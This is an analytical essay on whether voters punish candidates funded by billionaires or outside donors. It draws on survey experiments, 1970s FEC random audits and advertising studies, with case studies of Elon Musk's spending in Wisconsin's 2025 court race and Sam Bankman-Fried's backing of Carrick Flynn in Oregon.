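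People seem to use a candidate's funding mainly to judge whose side he is on. In Dowling and Miller's 2012 experiment, interest-group money made people 0.83 of a point less confident that the candidate would not serve special interests, nearly twice the fall in voting intention. It had no clear effect on whether they thought he could win. In Dudley and Neff's experiment, "cares more about donors than voters" was the only statement for which the average response moved from disagreement to agreement when the candidate took the money. Evidently quite a few people are still willing to vote for a candidate they think will look after his donors.

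*Voters are not blindly cynical about money in politics* (Donovan 2016) summarises research by Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan on when people think campaign money is corrupt. In a 2012 survey, a bare majority called a $5,000 contribution from an individual at least somewhat corrupt, and two-thirds said so of the same sum from a corporation or a union. Republicans were more suspicious of union money, which mostly helps Democrats, and Democrats were more suspicious of corporate money.

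This matches how partisans judge other conduct. In a September 2026 poll by UMass Amherst, 64% of Republicans called it very or extremely corrupt for a Democratic president to use federal agencies to investigate Republicans, but only 22% said so of a Republican president doing the same to Democrats. Democrats had a double standard too, though a smaller one.

The size of the gift matters less than one might expect. Bowler and Donovan told people that "someone" had spent money on independent television adverts criticising a candidate. A third thought this corrupt when the sum was $5,000, and 52% did when it was $1 million. When the money went directly to a candidate for such adverts, majorities called it corrupt whether the gift was $5,000 or $50. Landgrave says people are fine with small donations, which is probably true when attack adverts aren't mentioned.

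The purpose of a donation mattered much more than its size. Only 25% saw corruption in a $5,000 gift "for TV ads", but 73% did when the adverts were "negative". That 48-point rise compares with about 19 points when the donation was made 200 times larger. Some of the disapproval in polls may therefore be irritation with attack adverts. If so, a donor could avoid part of the backlash by paying for less negative ones.

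Voters may object less to union PACs than to corporate ones. Landgrave's early results suggest that Americans, including Republicans, are fairly comfortable with union PACs, perhaps because they see unions as run from the bottom up. This seems to conflict with Bowler and Donovan's 2012 finding that people were as suspicious of union money as of corporate money. Opinion may have changed since then, or a union PAC may sound more modest than a union writing a $5,000 cheque. People also think unions are fairly weak. In the Ipsos poll, 18% said unions had gained influence over campaigns in the past ten years, while 61% said so of corporations.

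### The missing experiment on billionaires

None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that a particular billionaire is funding a candidate, or that the money comes from another state. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although it would be the most direct test of the backlash claim. "Interest groups" is a vague phrase, and naming a famous donor might well reduce support for a candidate more. When Navigator Research (2026) asked registered voters whose influence on politics worried them most, billionaire CEOs, wealthy donors and large corporations came top.

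However, voters also associate a famous funder with a party. In the YouGov poll, 53% of voters had an unfavourable view of Elon Musk and 54% had an unfavourable view of the Republican Party. If many of these are the same people, learning that Musk supports a Republican will mostly annoy voters who wouldn't have voted for the candidate anyway. An experiment would have to report the effect among supporters of the candidate's own party separately, and ideally compare a disliked billionaire with an obscure one who had given the same amount.

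Election records are a poor way to measure how voters react to a candidate's funders. Alexander (2005), in *Good Money and Bad Money*, looked at out-of-state donations, PAC donations and candidates' own money in open-seat House races between 1996 and 2002. Some kinds of money were associated with winning and others with losing, though the district's partisan leaning mattered more. PACs tend to back likely winners, so even a strong link between PAC money and victory would not show that voters tolerate PAC money.

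### Why the penalty in a real election could be different

The experiments probably overstate the penalty in most races. The candidates are invented, so respondents have little else to judge them by. In a real race, other information can outweigh the funding cue. The cue is also hard to miss in an experiment, because it is one of only a few sentences on the screen. Finally, giving a candidate a lower rating has no consequences for respondents, and they may want to appear to care about who funds candidates.

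The invented candidates also have no opponents. In a real race the other candidate usually has donors too, and a voter who dislikes both sets of donors has no reason to switch. The money in these experiments also goes to the candidate, who chose to accept it. People are slower to blame a candidate for what an outside group does, as the experiments on attack adverts found. Dudley and Neff say researchers still need to find out whether voters connect outside spending with the candidate.

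If the 8-point penalty in the 2010 experiment carried over to real votes and a quarter of voters learned about the funding before voting, the candidate would lose 2 points overall, enough to decide a close race. The penalty could be larger than the experiments imply, because respondents read about the money once, while an opponent can repeat a donor's name for months.

### Candidates who refuse the money

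Some candidates refuse certain donations in the hope of winning votes. The most common promise is to reject money from corporate PACs, which are run by companies and funded mainly by their employees. A stricter version, described in Campaign Legal Center's *No PAC Money Pledges Are in*, also rules out union PACs and ideological ones such as the National Rifle Association's. In *Rejecting Pacs and Expecting Small-Dollars*, Jenkins counted 52 incoming members of the Congress elected in 2018 who had pledged to refuse corporate PAC money. In 2026 the campaign group End Citizens United announced that 200 candidates had joined a programme that includes the same promise.

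Candidates who promise to refuse corporate PAC money give up less than it may seem. The $5,000 limit on a PAC's gift to a candidate has not changed since 1974, and a company's executives can still donate personally. Fortune (2019) reported that in the 2018 cycle corporate PACs gave Democrats about $149 million, while individuals connected with businesses gave them about $921 million.

Landgrave says that small donors often replace 70 to 80% of what a candidate loses by refusing PAC money. He credits the figure to an earlier paper by his co-author, probably Jenkins (2020), a study of Democrats in the 2018 congressional elections. Its abstract reports that candidates who took the pledge received less from business, labour and ideological PACs and more from individuals, including small donors. The abstract gives no replacement rate, so the 70 to 80% is best treated as a rough estimate from one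 unusual year.

Two other results in the same abstract are less encouraging for reformers. Some of the extra money came from individuals with ties to business, so part of what candidates refused may have come back as personal donations. Jenkins also found that the pledge brought no electoral benefit. This is the closest thing to a real-world check on the experiments, and it suggests that the reward for refusing is too small to detect in election results, or that too few voters hear about the pledge. It is not conclusive, because candidates who take the pledge differ from those who don't in ways that are hard to adjust for.

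Famous politicians find it easiest to refuse corporate PAC money. Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, told WhoWhatWhy that the decision depends less on ideology than on how well known a politician is nationally. Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised over $1.1 million in 2018, the last cycle in which he took corporate PAC money. Between January 2025 and June 2026 he raised more than $750,000, according to Spotlight PA (2026), and he credits C-SPAN and social media for many of his small donations. Less prominent House Democrats complained to the same outlet that without corporate money they struggle to pay their party dues. Landgrave doubts that small donors would make up the difference if every candidate refused, because the number of people who give in response to a refusal may be limited.

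Corporate money can also reach these candidates through their colleagues. Many politicians run leadership PACs, which raise money to give to other candidates and can accept corporate donations. A second Spotlight PA (2026) article reports that Democratic leadership PACs had given candidates $24 million by the end of June 2026, up from nearly $21 million at the same point in 2024.

The usual pledges leave out the biggest sums, because a candidate cannot refuse money that a super PAC spends without asking him. The People's Pledge is meant to address this. Brad Lander signed it in March 2026 while challenging Representative Dan Goldman in a New York primary, and called on Goldman to do the same. According to The American Prospect (2026), candidates who sign agree to give campaign money to charity whenever outside groups advertise, at 50% of the cost for a registered PAC and 75% for a dark-money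 super PAC. A $2 million dark-money campaign would cost the candidate $1.5 million, twice what McGovern raised in eighteen months.

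## When the votes lost exceed the votes the money buys

Refusing outside money, as the People's Pledge asks candidates to do, helps a candidate only if the money would have lost him more votes than it won. The same balance decides whether a donor's support is worth having:

N(m) = G(m) − A(m) × P − C(m)

The donor spends m dollars. N is the net effect on the candidate's vote share, in percentage points. G is what he gains from the adverts and organising. A is the share of voters who learn of the funder before they vote, and P is the average funding penalty among them. C is what he loses to counter-mobilisation, meaning the extra turnout, donations and volunteering for the other side that the donor's involvement provokes.

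The outcome depends heavily on A. Suppose, for example, that the adverts gain the candidate 2 points, the penalty is 10 points and there is no counter-mobilisation. If 9% of voters know about the donor, the candidate loses 0.9 points, for a net gain of 1.1. If 60% know, he loses 6 points, for a net loss of 4. He breaks even when 20% know. The table adds some counter-mobilisation and keeps everything else the same.

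| Points lost to counter-mobilisation (C) | Net effect if 9% know | Net effect if 60% know | Share of voters at which he breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.1 | −4.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | +0.6 | −4.5 | 15% |
| 1 | +0.1 | −5.0 | 10% |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | −5.5 | 5% |

When few voters have heard of a donor, losing one point to counter-mobilisation wipes out nearly all his gain. In practice, awareness of the donor (A) and counter-mobilisation (C) probably rise together, because people who volunteer against a donor also tell their neighbours about him.

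The size of the penalty compared with the gain matters too. If P were 1.5 points and C were zero, the candidate would come out ahead even if every voter knew who was paying.

### Where more spending stops helping

Extra spending stops helping when N stops rising, because the next dollar then loses as many votes as it wins. This happens well before the money does net harm. If the penalty P is constant, the limit is where G′(m) = A′(m) × P + C′(m), with each prime (′) marking the change per extra dollar.

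As another example, suppose the gain in points is the square root of the spending in millions, so $4 million buys 2 points and $16 million buys 4. Suppose also that every extra $1 million makes another 2% of voters aware of the donor, that the penalty is still 10 points and that C is zero. The candidate's net gain then peaks at 1.25 points, when spending reaches $6.25 million. Spending beyond that reduces the gain, and above $25 million he is worse off than he would be with no money at all.

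This kind of cap doesn't necessarily hold for a donor with practically unlimited money. A cannot go above 100%, so once everybody knows who is paying, extra spending cannot put off anyone else, and any votes it wins are a net gain. In the example, everyone knows by the time spending reaches $50 million, and the candidate is nearly 3 points down. At $100 million he is back to even, and beyond that he is ahead. No House campaign could usefully absorb that much, but the example shows that the loss from notoriety has a limit and does not keep growing with each dollar spent.

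The cap holds at every level of spending only if adverts eventually stop working, or if the penalty or the counter-mobilisation keeps growing with spending. The penalty probably doesn't grow much, since Bowler and Donovan found that the size of a gift has only a modest effect on whether people call it corrupt.

### Whether the penalty survives a party label

The 8-point penalty in the 2010 experiment came from people who rated a single candidate. In a later experiment, 390 participants who lived in US states that hold ballot measures chose between two invented candidates for governor in each of several rounds. The experiment used a conjoint design, in which every detail in the two profiles varies at random so that researchers can separate the effect of each. Everyone saw five facts about each candidate's funding: the total raised, the average donation, the type of the largest donor, that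 donor's share of the money, and whether most donations came from inside the state. Half also saw each candidate's party, ideology and previous experience.

People who saw only the candidates' funding reacted to it strongly. They avoided candidates who had a high average donation, depended heavily on a single donor, or got most of their money from other states, and favoured those whose largest donor was a labour union.

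Almost all of this disappeared among people who also saw party, ideology and experience. The advantage from union money fell to about a tenth of its original size. The only funding fact that still made a detectable difference was whether most of the money came from inside the state, and that effect shrank to a third of its original size.

The same participants voted on four ballot measures (a minimum wage increase, a carbon tax, marijuana legalisation and a bond to pay for sewage works) after seeing who funded each side. Across the four, in-state money was again the only thing that helped, even though the lack of party labels might have made funding matter more. People seem to have voted on views they already held about the policies, much as they had voted by party in the governor's race. The sewage bond was a partial exception. Few people have strong feelings about sewage bonds, and support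 for this one was higher when the campaign for it had a low average donation.

The sample was small and leaned Democratic (46% Democrats, 15% Republicans), and an effect too small to detect among 390 people could still decide a close election. Like the earlier experiments, this one did not name a billionaire. But participants reacted to the same facts when they had no other information, so they had clearly read and understood them. The funding penalty in a general election is probably real but much smaller than 8 points.

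The result on in-state money is a problem for national donors, because a super PAC that spends in dozens of districts is an outsider in nearly all of them. An opponent who points this out would be using the only funding cue that still had an effect when people knew the candidates' parties.

The penalty may be smaller still among voters who learn about the donor. People who read about campaign finance tend to follow politics closely, and many of them chose a party long ago. In an experiment, a random half of the participants learn about the donor, but in a real race the news first reaches the people who are hardest to persuade.

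### The random audits of the 1970s

The best evidence from real elections comes from random audits by the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FEC, then a new agency, wanted to check whether members of Congress had obeyed the campaign finance rules in 1976. It lacked the staff to audit all 435 House seats, so it had a computer pick 10% of them at random, according to Wood and Grose in *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*. Their *Transparency and the Federal Election Commission* reports that the agency settled on this policy only in November 1976, so candidates could not have behaved better during the campaign because they expected an audit. The FEC released most of the results in 1978.

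The auditors found violations in 43% of cases, including illegal spending and contributions above the legal limit. Presumably a similar share of the other members had broken the rules too, but nobody had audited them. The random draw therefore separates the effect of exposure from the effect of being the kind of politician who breaks rules.

Wood and Grose wrote in Good Authority that members whose FEC audits revealed violations did about 5 percentage points worse at the next general election than unaudited members. *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators’ Election Outcomes and Behavior* (Grose and Wood 2021), the published version of the research, adds that audited members were more likely to retire and had closer races if they stayed, especially when the audit had found violations. Audited members seem to have been worried, since those with violations made an average of three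 more trips home to their districts than unaudited members, and even those with clean audits travelled more.

In the formula, the 5 points are A × P, the loss across the whole electorate, including people who never heard about the audit. If half the voters in a district had heard about it, the penalty among them would have been 10 points. A loss that large would exceed the gain from most advertising campaigns.

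The estimate is less certain than the random selection of seats suggests. Ten percent of the House is about 43 seats, so fewer than 20 members can have had violations. The statistical method, two-stage least squares, presumably attributes the whole difference between audited and unaudited members to the violations, which is right only if a clean audit loses a member no votes. Wood and Grose suspect that some voters took any audit as a sign of wrongdoing, because the FEC did not publish the list of randomly chosen seats in advance. If so, a violation reduced a member's vote by less than 5 points. But if the members in the most trouble retired, the results leave out the largest losses.

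The bigger difficulty is applying the result to a lawful donor in 2026. These members had broken the law themselves, four years or less after Watergate, when voters crossed party lines more readily. A candidate supported by a billionaire's super PAC has broken no law and may never have met the billionaire. Scott Basinger studied scandals in the following four decades and found no link between campaign finance violations and vote share, though he had no random audits to rely on. But Grose and Wood find that such scandals were associated with lower vote shares in the 2000s. So 5 points is probably close to the most a candidate could expect to lose over an unpopular but legal donor, unless the opponent builds a whole campaign around the donor.

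### What adverts achieve in general elections

Money also buys few votes in a general election. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments in which real campaigns chose at random which voters to contact. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have no effect on whom people vote for. Zero effect is also their best guess for television and online adverts, for which they had less evidence. Contacting people months before the election often changed their minds, but the effect wore off before they voted.

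Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger test of online adverts in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, with about 37,000 participants on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the last six weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign. This had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge, perhaps partly because campaigns mostly showed their adverts to existing supporters, often to ask for money.

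This does not prove that online adverts waste money, because they are so cheap. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the experiment, the results rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000, while earlier research put the figure for television at about 6. The true figure for online adverts could be anywhere from zero to several times that of television.

The most useful evidence on television advertising comes from comparing neighbouring counties in the same state that are similar but belong to different broadcast markets, and so see different numbers of adverts. Between 2000 and 2018, a lead of 100 airings in the last two months of a general election gained a presidential candidate about 0.02 points. The same lead gained about 0.05 points in a Senate race, 0.08 or 0.09 in a House race, and around 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. Voters learn more from adverts for treasurer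 candidates, about whom they know next to nothing, than from adverts for presidential candidates, about whom they already know a lot.

At the House rate, gaining the 2 points in the worked example would take a lead of 2,200 to 2,500 airings. That is a large lead, since the House race with the most broadcast adverts in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending*, a special election in Tennessee, had about 8,500 airings in total. Television can still be a good buy in a close race. The county comparisons put the price of a vote at about $200 in Senate elections, so a $2 million advantage would gain about 10,000 votes. They also show little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes, which weakens the idea that a cap appears simply because adverts stop working.

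Super PAC spending seems to do less than this. Data4Democracy's *How to Fight GOP Corruption* reports an analysis of 1.2 million precinct results in which doubling the opponent's super PAC spending shifted the vote by 0.02%, or about 75 votes in a typical House district. The candidates' own fundraising had about 13 times the effect. The article argues that Democrats should refuse money from the biggest donors, and a small effect helps its case. But it acknowledges the main weakness of the analysis, which is that both parties' donors spend heavily in the same competitive districts, so past results are weak evidence of what would happen if one side stopped.

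Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, addresses that problem with a model of House elections in which candidates, parties and super PACs respond to each other. He too finds that super PACs have changed outcomes only slightly, with a small advantage to Republicans, because spending on one side largely cancels spending on the other. When he simulates a ban that applies to only one party, the results become lopsided. G can therefore be substantial unless the other side matches the money, in which case it is close to zero. A donor whose involvement prompts rival donors to match him loses most of his gain, even if no voter objects to him.

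### Why primaries raise both sides of the balance

The funding penalty should be larger in a primary, where party labels don't separate the candidates and voters can punish a candidate without helping the other party. The conjoint experiment did not include a primary, and nobody seems to have run one that does.

Adverts should also be more persuasive when party labels don't help voters choose. Kalla and Broockman explain the null result in general elections by noting that most voters already agree with their party on the issues, so new facts about a candidate give them no reason to switch. In a primary, an advert may be the only thing a voter has heard about either candidate. Their pooled experiments show meaningful persuasion in primaries and ballot measure campaigns.

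Money also goes further in a primary because fewer people vote. If a House general election has 300,000 voters and the primary has 60,000, then 3,000 votes are 1 point in the general and 5 points in the primary. (These are round numbers for illustration.)

The direct evidence on primary adverts is less favourable to donors than this suggests. *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) combined surveys of over 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016. Candidates advertise most where they expect to do well or badly, which makes simple comparisons misleading. Bird and Peress avoided this problem by studying people who saw adverts meant for voters in a neighbouring state, since television stations in a state about to vote often reach viewers whose own primary is weeks away.

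Bird and Peress estimate the effect of a campaign that shows everyone ten adverts on average, more than most presidential candidates bought. In an evenly matched two-candidate race, ten positive adverts per person would gain the advertiser between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Ten negative ones would gain between 0.4 and 4.1, depending on the assumptions. Earlier estimates for the same amount of advertising in presidential general elections range from 1.5 to nearly 6 points, and they conclude that adverts are, if anything, somewhat less effective in primaries.

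This counts against the view that money always buys more in primaries, but presidential primaries are unusual. The press covers them for months, and voters know most of the leading candidates. House primaries get little coverage, so they are probably more like the race for state treasurer. The study's participants were also weeks away from voting and may have paid less attention than people about to vote.

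In Republican House primaries, Cox estimates that a super PAC's dollar wins nearly as many votes as a dollar the candidate spends. In Democratic ones, super PACs have a smaller effect, which he can't estimate precisely. Cox attributes the difference partly to well-organised Republican funders such as the Koch brothers, though it would also fit a stronger dislike of outside money among Democrats. His methods for separating cause from effect are weaker for primaries than for general elections.

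Donors behave as if primaries are worth the money. According to the Texas Tribune (2026), outside groups paid for 89% of the nearly $4.6 million of television, digital and radio advertising in the state's 2026 congressional runoffs, which are held when nobody wins the primary outright. Their share was 29% in 2020. The Wesleyan Media Project found that outside groups had paid for over 60% of House and Senate advertising nationally by early March 2026. But donors can be wrong about what works, and their win rates, including those of the AI super PACs, are weak evidence because donors can pick likely winners.

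One of the Texas groups shows how large the penalty in a primary could get. In a Democratic primary near San Antonio, the group, which seemed to be aligned with Republicans, was promoting a candidate with a history of antisemitic comments, apparently because that candidate would be easier to beat in November. A Democrat who learned this would have an excellent reason to vote for somebody else, so the group's adverts could only work on people who didn't know who was behind them.

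### Which way the balance tips

In a House general election, a lead of 1,000 ad airings is worth 0.8 or 0.9 points. A guess consistent with the conjoint experiment is that the candidate would lose 2 points if every voter knew the source of the money. By this rough estimate, the money would lose more votes than it gained only if more than about 40% of voters knew the source, and few donors are that well known in a House race.

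For a primary, the closest available estimate of the penalty is the 6 points a candidate lost among members of his own party because of interest-group money. Bird and Peress estimate that positive adverts gain 1.7 to 3.0 points, so the candidate would break even if the penalty applied to between 28% and 50% of voters. If counter-mobilisation took away 1 point, the range would fall to between 12% and 33%. If the donor were twice as unpopular and there were no counter-mobilisation, it would be 14% to 25%. These figures combine advert effects from presidential primaries with a penalty from a survey about an imaginary congressman, so they could easily be off by a factor of two.

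The evidence therefore favours the donor in an ordinary race. It is fairly strong for general elections, where party loyalty limits both the gain and the damage, and a donor's money is more likely to achieve nothing than to backfire badly. It is weak for primaries because no study has measured the gain, the penalty and how many voters knew in the same primary. A determined opponent could also plausibly push awareness past the break-even point.

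A donor whose spending loses more votes than it wins may still have influence. Cox finds that super PACs also affect the positions candidates take, and that incumbents respond more to the threat from hostile super PACs than to the wishes of friendly ones. An incumbent who moderates her position to avoid a $5 million attack has given the donor some of what he wanted, without his running an advert that could provoke a backlash.

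## How opponents turn a donor into a campaign issue

In an ordinary race, too few voters know about the donor for his money to hurt his candidate much. Opponents can change that by advertising his name, and they may also attract money and volunteers from people who dislike him. The best-known attempt came in the 2025 election for a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in which Elon Musk spent over $20 million and his candidate lost by 10 points. Musk's involvement may have lost his candidate some votes, but it probably didn't decide the race, although many Democrats concluded that it did.

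### Musk in Wisconsin

Wisconsin elects its Supreme Court justices in April, in officially nonpartisan contests. Before the 2025 election, liberals had a 4–3 majority, but one of them was retiring, and cases on abortion, union rights and the state's congressional map could reach the court. Susan Crawford, a county judge with Democratic support, ran against Brad Schimel, a former Republican attorney general. Republicans invited the outside money. According to the Washington Examiner's *Former Gov. Scott Walker behind push to get Trump, Musk involved*, Walker and a strategist had been planning since the previous autumn how to interest Trump in the race and bring in enough money to make it competitive.

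Estimates of Musk's spending range from $21 million to $25 million, depending on what they include. The state news site WisPolitics counted $21.7 million from two groups aligned with him, America PAC and Building America's Future, plus $3 million he gave to the state Republican Party. The party in turn put $9.6 million into Schimel's campaign.

That count leaves out what Musk's side paid voters. One of his groups offered $100 to anyone who signed a petition against "activist judges", and another $100 for each person they got to sign. Three signers received $1 million each. Musk handed over two of those cheques at a rally in Green Bay, two days before the vote. Wisconsin's attorney general sued to stop the payments, but the state Supreme Court declined to rule on the case.

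Musk gave his opponents other material too. Tesla had sued Wisconsin in January over a law that bars carmakers from opening dealerships. Ax and Trotta (2025) pointed out in *Wisconsin votes in high-profile judicial race after millions spent by Musk* that the case could end up before the court whose new member he was helping to choose. Swenson and Bauer of the Associated Press reported that a group he backed was running adverts and text messages that attacked Crawford while appearing to support her.

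Crawford was already arguing that Schimel was too close to rich donors before Musk arrived. Her chief strategist, Patrick Guarasci, told The Washington Times (2025) that Musk let the campaign make the same point more loudly, because he was the biggest example of it. Crawford called her opponent "Elon Schimel", and The Contrarian's *The rhetorical genius of “Elon Schimel”* recommended the nickname to other Democrats. An advert in the Democrats' "People v. Musk" campaign claimed that Schimel "is for sale". Schimel's spokesman replied that Crawford had billionaire backers of her own, Wisconsin Public Radio reported.

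### The money that Musk's money provoked

Counter-mobilisation is easiest to see in Crawford's fundraising. She raised $33.7 million, about twice the $16.7 million that Janet Protasiewicz raised when she won a seat for the liberals in 2023. Excluding transfers from the state Democratic Party, the total rose from about $7 million to $22 million. Donors outside Wisconsin gave Crawford $14.7 million and Schimel $1.1 million. Her adviser Sam Roecker told WisPolitics that people gave because they were upset and wanted a way to fight back.

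The extra $15 million comes to about 60 cents for every dollar Musk spent, and each dollar could buy Crawford more advertising than it could buy him, because television stations charge candidates less than they charge outside groups. John Leiber, the Republican state treasurer, who led the party's review of the defeat, said in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Wisconsin Republicans Reconsider Fundraising, Messaging* (2025) that a campaign's dollar is sometimes worth as much as two dollars from an outside group. At that rate, Crawford could buy as much airtime with $15 million as Musk could with $30 million. Her side spent about twice as much on advertising as Schimel's, although his side spent about $3 million more in total.

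Musk was not responsible for all of the extra money. Crawford was already ahead in spending in February, before most of Musk's money had arrived, and the state Democratic Party had spent years building a national network of donors. Trump had also just returned to office, which gave Democrats other reasons to donate. The 60 cents is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. But if even half of it was a response to Musk, his involvement prompted donations that funded a good part of Crawford's campaign.

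### Whether he cost Schimel the election

The simplest check is to compare the result with the court races before and after it, in which nobody spent on Musk's scale.

| Year | Liberal candidate | Conservative candidate | Votes cast | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 55.4% | 44.4% | 1.84 million | $56 million |
| 2025 (Musk) | 55.0% | 44.9% | 2.36 million | $115 million |
| 2026 | 60.1% | 39.8% | 1.51 million | under $9 million |

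Schimel lost by slightly less than the conservative candidate had two years earlier. Liberal candidates won 55.7% of the vote in 2018 and 55.2% in 2020, though they narrowly lost in 2019. Marquette Law School's *The 2025 Election Might be Wisconsin’s New April “Normal”* (2025) concludes from this record that a ten-point liberal win has become the usual result, and that it can be explained without assuming voters changed their minds.

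In 2026 the conservative candidate, Maria Lazar, ran without Musk's support and lost by 20 points, 10 more than Schimel in 2025. That difference doesn't measure what Musk's support did for Schimel, because Lazar's opponent raised seven times as much as she did and control of the court was not at stake. Only 12% of voters had heard a lot about the race, according to a March 2026 poll published by WisPolitics. Still, if Musk had been the main reason for the 2025 defeat, the next conservative should have done better without him.

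Turnout gives the backlash claim more support. Half of Wisconsin's adults voted in 2025, up from 40% in 2023. Schimel won 244,000 more votes than the conservative had in 2023, and Crawford won 279,000 more than the liberal had. *Crawford Was Ahead Through Entire Election* (Murphy, 2025) reports that Schimel's campaign had calculated he could win with 60% of Trump's November total. He got 62%, which would have been enough at 2023 turnout, but lost badly because Crawford got 78% of Kamala Harris's total. Murphy thinks Musk and Trump brought out voters on both sides.

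The Marquette analysis suggests that something extra was helping Crawford. In its rough model, the Wisconsinites most likely to vote lean Democratic and the least likely lean Republican, so half a million additional voters should have cut the liberal lead by more than the one point it fell. Anger at Musk could explain the difference, but so could anger at Trump, who had returned to office ten weeks earlier.

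A better comparison is with Brittany Kinser, the Republican-backed candidate for state schools superintendent on the same ballot, who had no tie to Musk's money and lost by about 6 points. Riccardi and Beaumont (2025) report in *Wisconsin's vote in its 2025 state Supreme Court race* that Schimel lost by four points more than she did. The two races shared an electorate and a national mood, so these can't explain the gap. A switch of about 2% of voters, some 47,000 people, from Schimel to Crawford would produce a gap of that size.

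However, some of that gap existed before most of Musk's money arrived. Marquette Law School's *A month before the election, large percentages of registered voters lack opinions* (2025) reports that in a February poll, Kinser's net rating (favourable minus unfavourable) among people certain to vote was +7 and her opponent's was −5. Schimel's was −3 and Crawford's was 0. Kinser was also much less well known than Schimel, and people who know little about a candidate have less reason to vote against her.

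The comparison could also understate the damage. A Democrat who turned out because of Musk probably voted against Kinser too, lowering her result along with Schimel's. The four-point gap reflects only people who were going to vote anyway and changed their minds about the court.

The president's party usually does badly in elections like this one. In *How Democrats Won Wisconsin In 2025* (2025), Split Ticket's analysts compared precinct results with those of November 2024 and estimated that the people who voted in April had backed Harris by 7 points, in a state that Trump won by one. They therefore attributed about 70% of Crawford's lead to who voted and the rest to people who switched sides. That leaves about 3 points for everything that might have changed a Trump voter's mind, including Musk, abortion and tariffs. The analysts doubt that any campaigning by Musk could have erased the Democrats'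 turnout advantage, but their method cannot measure how many Democrats voted because of him.

Musk's side thought for a while that the money was helping. Axios' *Elon Musk group's playbook in Wisconsin's court race* (2025) reports that polling for Building America's Future had Schimel 13 points behind in early March and 5 points behind two weeks later. If voters were simply recoiling from the money, Schimel should have been losing ground. He then lost by 10, which is consistent with the adverts helping and the rally and the cheques hurting. But each poll had only 600 respondents, so chance alone could produce an 8-point change in the gap.

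Riccardi and Beaumont also report that Crawford's margins were higher where America PAC had been active, such as in Sauk County, which Trump had narrowly won and Crawford was carrying by 10 points. This is weak evidence that Musk's canvassers put people off, because Crawford kept a larger share of Harris's vote than Schimel did of Trump's in all 72 counties. She was gaining ground whether or not the canvassers had visited.

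### What voters thought of Musk

Musk was unpopular enough to be worth attacking. In the February poll, 41% of Wisconsin voters viewed him favourably and 53% unfavourably. This was worse than the Republican Party's rating and Trump's job approval, which was 48% to 51%. In a national Marquette Law School poll in late March, 38% viewed Musk favourably and 60% unfavourably.

Most people who disliked Musk were never going to vote for Schimel. Ninety-seven percent of Democrats viewed Musk unfavourably, compared with 58% of independents. Sixty percent of independents already disapproved of Trump, who had endorsed Schimel, so tying Schimel to Musk may have changed few independents' minds. Musk was less popular than Trump mainly among Republicans, 81% of whom liked Musk while 92% approved of Trump. Attacking Musk was probably most useful for giving Democrats a reason to vote and donate.

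*NEW IRG Poll* (2025), from the Institute for Reforming Government, a conservative think tank, surveyed 800 registered voters in the two weeks after the election. According to the institute, 48% gave Schimel's ties to Trump and Musk as the reason for not choosing him, twice as many as gave abortion. Trump and Musk were combined in one answer, so the figure doesn't show how many people objected to Musk alone. It's also unclear whether people were explaining their own vote or guessing why Schimel lost. In the same poll, 55% said that claims about Schimel being "bought off" with campaign contributions had influenced their vote, including 30% of Republicans. People often misjudge what influenced them, but 30% is a large share of Republicans to report this.

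Political scientists disagree about how much Musk mattered. Henrik Schatzinger of Ripon College told Spectrum News that Musk hurt Republicans more than he helped them, though Schatzinger thought tariffs mattered too. In Wisconsin Watch (2025), Julia Azari blamed the loss largely on resentment of Musk "coming in from on high". Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette poll, said the outcome had shifted by one percentage point at most, presumably compared with 2023.

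Given this evidence, Musk's net effect on the margin was probably between a small gain and a loss of about 4 points for Schimel. Even if Musk caused the whole gap between Schimel and Kinser, Schimel would still have lost by 6 points without him. Musk spent around $25 million and plausibly got nothing for it.

### Why Crawford's billionaires did less harm

Crawford had also taken money from billionaires, so Schimel could try the same attack. By late March, Axios reported, George Soros had given the state Democratic Party $1 million and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had given it $500,000. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was another donor. The party steered more than $11 million to Crawford, according to ProPublica, so some of the billionaires' money presumably reached her that way.

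This doesn't seem to have hurt Crawford much, though nobody measured the effect. Soros and Pritzker together gave less than 15% of what Musk spent, and they gave it through a party that voters already associated with her. Musk also held a rally in Green Bay and paid people to sign petitions, which neither of them did. If voters objected to billionaires' money as such, Crawford should have suffered too. They may have minded Musk's behaviour more, or Democrats may have forgiven their own side's donors, as partisans generally do.

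Wisconsin Republicans seem to have decided that the problem was how Musk spent the money. Their internal review recommended raising more money from other states, encouraging outside donors to give to the party or its candidates, and having outside groups reinforce the candidates' message "rather than overshadow" it. A billionaire who followed this advice would spend just as much, but opponents would find it harder to feature him in their adverts.

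### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, then the richest man in cryptocurrency, tried to get Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer, elected to Congress. Flynn was one of nine Democrats running in the primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $11 million to help him, including over $800,000 on late attacks on the front-runner, Andrea Salinas, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). House Majority PAC, a group close to the Democratic leadership, also backed Flynn, but he finished second to Salinas.

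Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) calculated that this spending came to $1,217 for each vote Flynn received, compared with about $101 for Salinas. His rivals attacked his backers for propping up an unknown with less experience than four women in the race. OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022) describes how the news that most of the money came from a cryptocurrency tycoon dominated the headlines. This was six months before Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, so the criticism did not depend on his being known as a fraudster.

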